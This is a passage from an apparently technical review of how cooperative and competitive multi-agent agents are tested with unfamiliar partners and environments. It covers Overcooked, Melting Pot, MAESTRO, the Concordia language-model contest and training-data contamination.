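The figure of 0.46 also points to an almost total failure. When scores can't be negative, their standard deviation across n layouts can't exceed √n times their average, and it reaches that limit only if all but one of the scores are zero. For 32 layouts, the limit is √32 × 0.46, or 2.6. If the published 2.6 is a standard deviation across layouts, then practically all of the reward came from a single kitchen with an average of about 15, and the other 31 contributed almost nothing. (With 28 layouts the limit would be 2.4, so on this reading 32 is the right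 count.)

Such a complete failure is a little suspicious, because many of the test layouts are plain square rooms and CEC agents cook well in Cramped Room, also a small open room, with its stations in almost any position. The agents may depend on familiar walls, but a mismatch between the two set-ups could produce the same result.

The training and test grids may differ in size. CEC pads its kitchens to 9 by 9 cells, the only size its network accepts, while the Challenge uses 6 by 9. Retraining CEC on the smaller grid means dropping some of its rotations, because Asymmetric Advantages is nine cells wide and doesn't fit when turned on its side. Keeping the larger grid means adding more wall around the test kitchens. If the extra wall goes on a different side than in training, the whole kitchen shifts to cells that were always solid during training. The number of stations could matter too,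 since CEC's generator puts two of each kind in every kitchen and the agents may never have seen a kitchen with only one pot.

CEC agents also normally train for more than seven times as many steps as the Challenge's agents. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they don't say how long they trained the CEC agents, how many they trained, or which grid they used.

Solvability is a less likely explanation. CEC's training kitchens are all solvable, which should be an advantage. The learned teacher's students also scored some points in every category of test kitchen, so no category was impossible.

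The most important missing number is the retrained agents' score in CEC's own kitchens. If they still did well there, the 0.46 would be good evidence that CEC agents depend on familiar walls, but if they also failed there, something went wrong in the retraining. Without that score, the result is a reason to doubt that CEC agents can cook in kitchens of any shape but does not show that they can't.

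The comparison with the Challenge's own methods adds little. Ruhdorfer and colleagues say that CEC did worse than their methods, such as the learned teacher. But the learned teacher scored only 19.9, about one soup per episode, and its interval of ± 22.2 is wide enough to include CEC's score. Agents trained on replayed kitchens averaged 0.5, about the same as CEC. In the standard kitchens, CEC did better than the learned teacher, averaging 130.5 with new partners while the teacher averaged 13.1 with its own copies. Each method outscored the other in the test its own designers built, although differences in set-up make the size of the gaps unreliable.

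### No reply so far

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the critique or independently repeated the experiment. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on CEC, cite the Challenge as one of the few earlier studies to train coordinating agents across many environments, but their main text doesn't address its criticism. They trained CECP in kitchens from CEC's generator and tested it inside the same walls, so the doubt about familiar walls applies equally to CECP. They do acknowledge that the variety of environments in training limits CECP's performance.

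The public code doesn't help to settle the matter, because it can't include the retraining. All the files in the benchmark's code repository, the University of Stuttgart's *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024), date from June 2024, ten months before the CEC paper. The Challenge's designers, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, have since moved on to a new training method. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2026), they report that choosing partners to suit the agent, and kitchens too where a generator is available, beats several alternatives on the Challenge, but a better score there would not explain why the CEC agents failed.

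A fairly simple experiment could test how much of the failure in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' test came from unfamiliar walls. CEC's generator draws on five wall patterns, so a tester could train agents on four and test them on the fifth, repeating this for each pattern. The grid, padding, number of stations and length of training would stay the same, and agents trained on all five patterns would provide the comparison. A collapse in performance in the kitchens with unfamiliar walls would support Ruhdorfer and colleagues, while a small drop would suggest that most of the failure in their test came from something else. Adding partners from other training methods, in both the familiar and the unfamiliar kitchens, would make this a two-by-two test.

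## Mixed-motive games, competition and language-model agents

In Overcooked, both chefs receive every reward, so neither gains when the other does badly. In many other games, a new co-player can gain by exploiting or beating the agent. The agent may then score low because the co-player is stronger or less helpful, rather than because the agent handles unfamiliar co-players badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. An agent that always cooperates scores 3 with its copy and 0 with a stranger who always defects. The most any agent can score against that stranger is 1, so only one point of the three-point drop is due to the agent's choice to cooperate.

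Regret, which some methods use to select training kitchens, isolates that last point. With a co-player ρ, it is

regret(π, ρ, m) = max over π′ of S(π′, ρ, m) − S(π, ρ, m)

where S now counts only the tested agent's own reward. Here regret is 1 − 0 = 1, although the score fell by 3. Wang and colleagues made a similar correction in Overcooked by dividing by the best possible score with each partner. Subtraction is safer in competitive games because scores there can be zero or negative.

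In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an agent averages zero against a copy of itself however well it plays, so the gap between its self-play and cross-play scores mostly measures the strength of the new opponents. Testers can avoid this by giving every agent the same opponents, or by calculating ratings from a tournament, as McKee and colleagues did in Capture the Flag.

### Melting Pot

Researchers at DeepMind built the largest suite of tests with held-out co-players, Melting Pot. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, divide each test into parts:

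- The **substrate** is the environment, including the map, the objects and the rules.
- The **focal population** is the group of agents under test.
- The **background population** is a group of held-out agents, or bots.
- A **scenario** is a substrate combined with a background population, with a fixed number of places for each group.

In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by eating berries, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns no reward in itself. One of the bots cleans only when other players do, so a focal agent has to do some cleaning itself to get the bot's help.

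The designers trained the bots with reinforcement learning, using special rewards for events such as eating an apple or zapping another player. For complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and wrote a short program to switch between them. They then watched each bot play 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that had not learned the intended behaviour.

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*. They acknowledge that the suite measures how agents cope with new partners but not new environments, because agents can train in the substrate without limit and only the bots are new to them in the test.

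Some researchers use the substrates without the bots. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that communicate, trains and tests its agents in four Melting Pot games but doesn't use the held-out scenarios. Its scores measure how well the agents learned to work with each other, but not how well they would work with unfamiliar partners.

The suite tests agents in three kinds of group. In "resident" scenarios, focal agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots join. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and have to adapt to the bots' conventions. In "universalisation" scenarios, every player is a copy of the same focal agent.

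Testing an agent with copies of itself tends to hide its dependence on its partners, but can expose it in universalisation scenarios, where copies of one agent fill every place. Leibo and colleagues trained groups of different agents together, which let each agent specialise. In a chemistry game where players must keep two cycles of reactions going, agents trained with the OPRE method did well in their training groups but poorly with only copies of themselves. Some agents had evidently learned one job and relied on others to do the rest.

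### Cooperative agents in new company

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, each in an ordinary version, where an agent learned from its own reward, and a "prosocial" version, where it learned from the whole group's reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The score was the average reward of the focal players, rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison got 0 and the best got 1.

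Prosocial agents did worse overall in the held-out scenarios. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two games about coordinating on a choice, the prosocial versions of two methods scored about as well as the ordinary versions in training, but they scored closer to random play when paired with the bots. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

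Exploitation explains only part of the prosocial agents' poor results. Group rewards also make learning harder, because an agent that does nothing still earns a reward when its teammates work. In the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, many prosocial agents did badly even in training. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random.

The main score also leaves out how the unfamiliar bots fare. On average, these bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents. Those agents were easier to exploit, but a tester who cares about everyone affected might prefer them.

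To get an upper reference for each scenario, Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenarios, like the oracles in Overcooked. The exploiters did not always score highest. In King of the Hill, a team game about holding the centre of the map, the bots were so strong that an exploiter starting from scratch had trouble learning anything. Ordinary agents had an easier start because their self-play opponents improved at the same pace. In Clean Up, the exploiters failed because each pursued only its own reward. An agent trained on the test is therefore an unreliable upper reference when interests conflict.

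### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest, based on the suite, that more than 100 teams joined. The contest used four substrates, including Clean Up. Teams could study 22 public scenarios, and the organisers held out another 51. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored above 1, the score of the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

For ten days before the final, teams could submit agents to 12 of the 51 scenarios, see their scores and make changes, so the final test was not fully held out. They never saw the bots or the code.

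A more serious problem is that the winner used a hard-coded policy written for each substrate. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to find out what the best entries were good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it seemed to demand, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and modelled each entry's expected score as a product of seven factors:

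expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

If a scenario makes demand j, λⱼ is the entry's ability to meet it. Otherwise, λⱼ is a "base chance" b, which is the same for every absent demand. An entry's expected score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is b⁷, so small differences in b matter a lot. The expected score is 0.48 if b is 0.90 and 0.70 if b is 0.95.

The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward social skill.

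This conclusion depends on the labels. The researchers dropped the demands that went with higher scores, and these may have included skills that the leaders had. Some of the remaining demands appeared in only a few scenarios. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders may simply have been better at moving around and collecting things.

Still, the hard-coded winner shows a weakness in any test that changes only the other players. Its designers could build their knowledge of four familiar maps into the policy, and the test could not penalise this. Running the entries on altered maps with the same bots would show how much the entries depended on that knowledge.

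### Choosing the level and the opponent together

MAESTRO is a training method for two-player competitive games that varies both the level and the opponent. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue that a teacher should choose them together, because an opponent's strengths depend on the level. For example, an opponent that attacks head-on is most dangerous in an open room, while a defensive one is most dangerous in a maze of winding corridors.

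They illustrate this with an invented table of an agent's regret against three opponents on four levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately picks those with the highest average regret, level 3 and opponent C. The agent's regret for that pair is 0.4. Its highest regret is 0.6, against opponent A on level 1, but the teacher misses that pair because neither A nor level 1 has the highest average.

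If regret were the sum of one number for the level and one for the opponent, choosing the highest of each separately would give the highest total regret. This fails when level and opponent interact, as in a two-by-two test with a joint shortfall.

MAESTRO looks for the worst pairs as follows:

1. It saves frozen copies of the agent during training, to use as opponents, and gives each one its own store of levels.
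2. It usually picks the opponent whose store contains the highest regret, but gives every other opponent a small chance.
3. Half the time, the agent trains against this opponent on a level from its store.
4. The rest of the time, the two play on a newly generated level. MAESTRO estimates the agent's regret and stores the level if the estimate is high enough, but the agent does not learn from this game.

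As with impossible kitchens, regret is zero on a level where the players can't reach each other. It is also zero against an opponent that no one can beat.

In LaserTag, one of its two test games, MAESTRO estimates regret by comparing the agent's predicted return on a level with the highest return seen there so far. If the agent has always lost on a level, this estimate can be close to zero even though a better player would win. The method may then miss some of the weaknesses it is meant to find.

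### New tracks and new opponents

Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents to play two competitive games. In LaserTag, two players try to tag each other in a grid with walls, and each sees only the 5 by 5 area in front of it. The first to tag the other gains 1 point, and the other player loses 1. In the second game, cars race on a closed track and can push and block each other. The researchers trained the agents on generated levels and tracks, then tested them on 13 LaserTag levels designed by people and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

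They compared MAESTRO with six alternatives that chose levels and opponents separately, one for each combination of two ways of choosing levels and three ways of choosing opponents. Agents from every method played agents from every other method on the held-out levels. Each method had ten training runs in LaserTag and five in racing, and each pair of methods played 6,500 games of LaserTag and 2,625 races.

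Samvelyan and colleagues report that MAESTRO had the highest average return in both games, and that in racing it did better than each of the six alternatives. All the agents faced new levels and new opponents together, so the ranking is fair for that combination. But there were no matching tests in which only the level or only the opponent was new, so we can't tell whether MAESTRO's advantage came from handling new levels, new opponents or both together.

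Samvelyan and colleagues report two further results on whether the benefit comes from choosing levels and opponents as pairs. They estimated an agent's regret against every stored opponent on 16 random levels, and found that the level and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret. This is weak evidence, because random errors in the estimates could easily produce the same result. The second result is stronger evidence. When they kept the stores of levels but picked the opponent either at random or by how often the agent lost to it, both versions did worse than full MAESTRO in LaserTag.

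In a comparison on four LaserTag levels and three racing tracks, MAESTRO agents also beat specialists that had each trained for the same number of updates on only the level or track being tested. This is impressive because the MAESTRO agents had not trained on those levels or tracks, but the specialists may have been weak players, as the single-level agents were in Capture the Flag.

MAESTRO's success has not carried over to cooperation. In Overcooked tests by You and colleagues, it did worse than choosing kitchens at random. Samvelyan and colleagues designed MAESTRO for purely competitive games, and their mathematical guarantee covers only those. They prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the agent plays a best response to the opponents and levels that maximise its regret. They leave cooperative and mixed-motive games to later work.

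### The Concordia contest

Language-model agents can negotiate, make promises and threaten each other in ordinary language, so they can play games that are hard to build on a grid. Concordia is a text-based simulator for such games. Each agent writes what it wants to do, and a game master, which is also a program built on a language model, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest.

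The contest had five substrates:

- Friends choose a pub together, but prefer different ones, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk to each other and then play classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

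Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. Sharing one model kept teams with more money from buying a better one, but the results describe a single small model from 2024 and are poor evidence about what current models can do.

The organisers held out both scenarios and background agents for the final test. The held-out scenarios changed the time and place of each story and the number of players but kept the underlying dilemmas, so the change of environment was fairly mild. Some of the held-out background agents were uncooperative, to check that entries would not cooperate blindly. The best entries then played each other.

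Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Their scores averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than the contest's baseline, the rational agent. Average scores were low in most of the 14 held-out scenarios but close to 0.9 in one.

Smith and colleagues report a standard error of 0.005 for the average, which is far too small for a claim about new scenarios in general. If the average score had a standard deviation of 0.2 across scenarios, for example, the standard error with 14 scenarios would be about 0.05, ten times as large.

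They also looked at what made scenarios difficult, using tags they had assigned before the contest for the skills they expected each scenario to require. Tags such as persuasion, negotiation and coordination were associated with scores 10 to 20 percentage points lower. But in the published list of substrates, only the reality show has the tag for following conventions, and only the pub game has the tag for coordination, so the effects of those two tags could have come from anything else that was hard about those games.

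Several participants said their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. The new background agents, especially the uncooperative ones, could also explain the drop, since a merchant facing a stubborn buyer may earn less however well it bargains.

The contest tested new environments and new co-players together, not separately. The scenarios and submitted agents are available, so a researcher should still be able to separate the two effects by running the same agents in each combination of old or new stories and old or new background agents. Comparing each score with the best score any entry achieved in the same combination would roughly correct for stubborn co-players.

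Such a test would still leave out another kind of new partner, an agent that runs on a different language model. Two entries from different teams may use very different code, but because both run on Gemma 2, they are likely to use similar phrasing and treat similar prices as fair. This makes them somewhat like Overcooked agents trained by one method from different seeds. To test whether agents can work with other models, a researcher could keep the code the same, pair each model with every other model, and repeat this in familiar and new scenarios. The comparison should also include each model paired with itself, since a weak partner can lower the score even if there is no miscommunication between the two models.

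### What a language model has already seen

An Overcooked agent starts training with a random network, so its designers can list every kitchen and partner it has trained with. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone builds an agent with them. That text may include the test itself or a discussion of how to play it, a problem called contamination.

Contamination can affect the environment axis even when a scenario is new. The Concordia contest's organisers chose Gemma 2 before the final, so its training data could not have included the held-out scenarios if they were still private. But the data probably included many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and a scenario with a new time and place can still contain that familiar game. The scenarios are now public, so models trained since then may have been trained on them. That possibility makes a high score from a newer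 model harder to interpret.

A tester can check for recalled answers by changing the game's scores and keeping its story. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters score 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare scores 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone scores 0. If the tester raises the hare hunter's score to 5 when the other hunts the stag, hunting a hare scores more whatever the other hunter does, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

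A model whose goal is to maximise its own score in a single round should switch to the hare. If it still hunts the stag, it may be repeating the usual advice for the familiar story or may just be bad at comparing numbers. The tester can distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same numbers without the story. Smith and colleagues cite Tomer Ullman's related 2023 finding that language models failed trivially altered tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Current models may do better, but the method is still useful.

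On the partner axis, a model's training data may describe many agents similar to a background agent, even if the model was never trained with that particular one. Smith and colleagues based their background agents on common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. These patterns suit a test of social skill, but they are also standard in the literature on cooperation.

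Language models may also have seen published coordination problems in training. Two models that pull the tenth lever in the game of Hu and colleagues may have worked out that it is the only one that stands out, or may have seen the answer in training. If the tester changes the payoffs so that a different lever is the only one that stands out, a model relying on the published answer will pull the wrong one.

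A background agent with an unusual private rule, such as accepting an offer only if the previous one was rejected, is a stronger test of adaptation. Prior reading would be little help, so the tested agent would have to learn the rule during the game. The tester could check whether its offers change as evidence accumulates, and whether they change again when a partner with a different rule takes over. Using the same partners in familiar and newly written stories would show whether the agent adapts equally well when the environment is also new.
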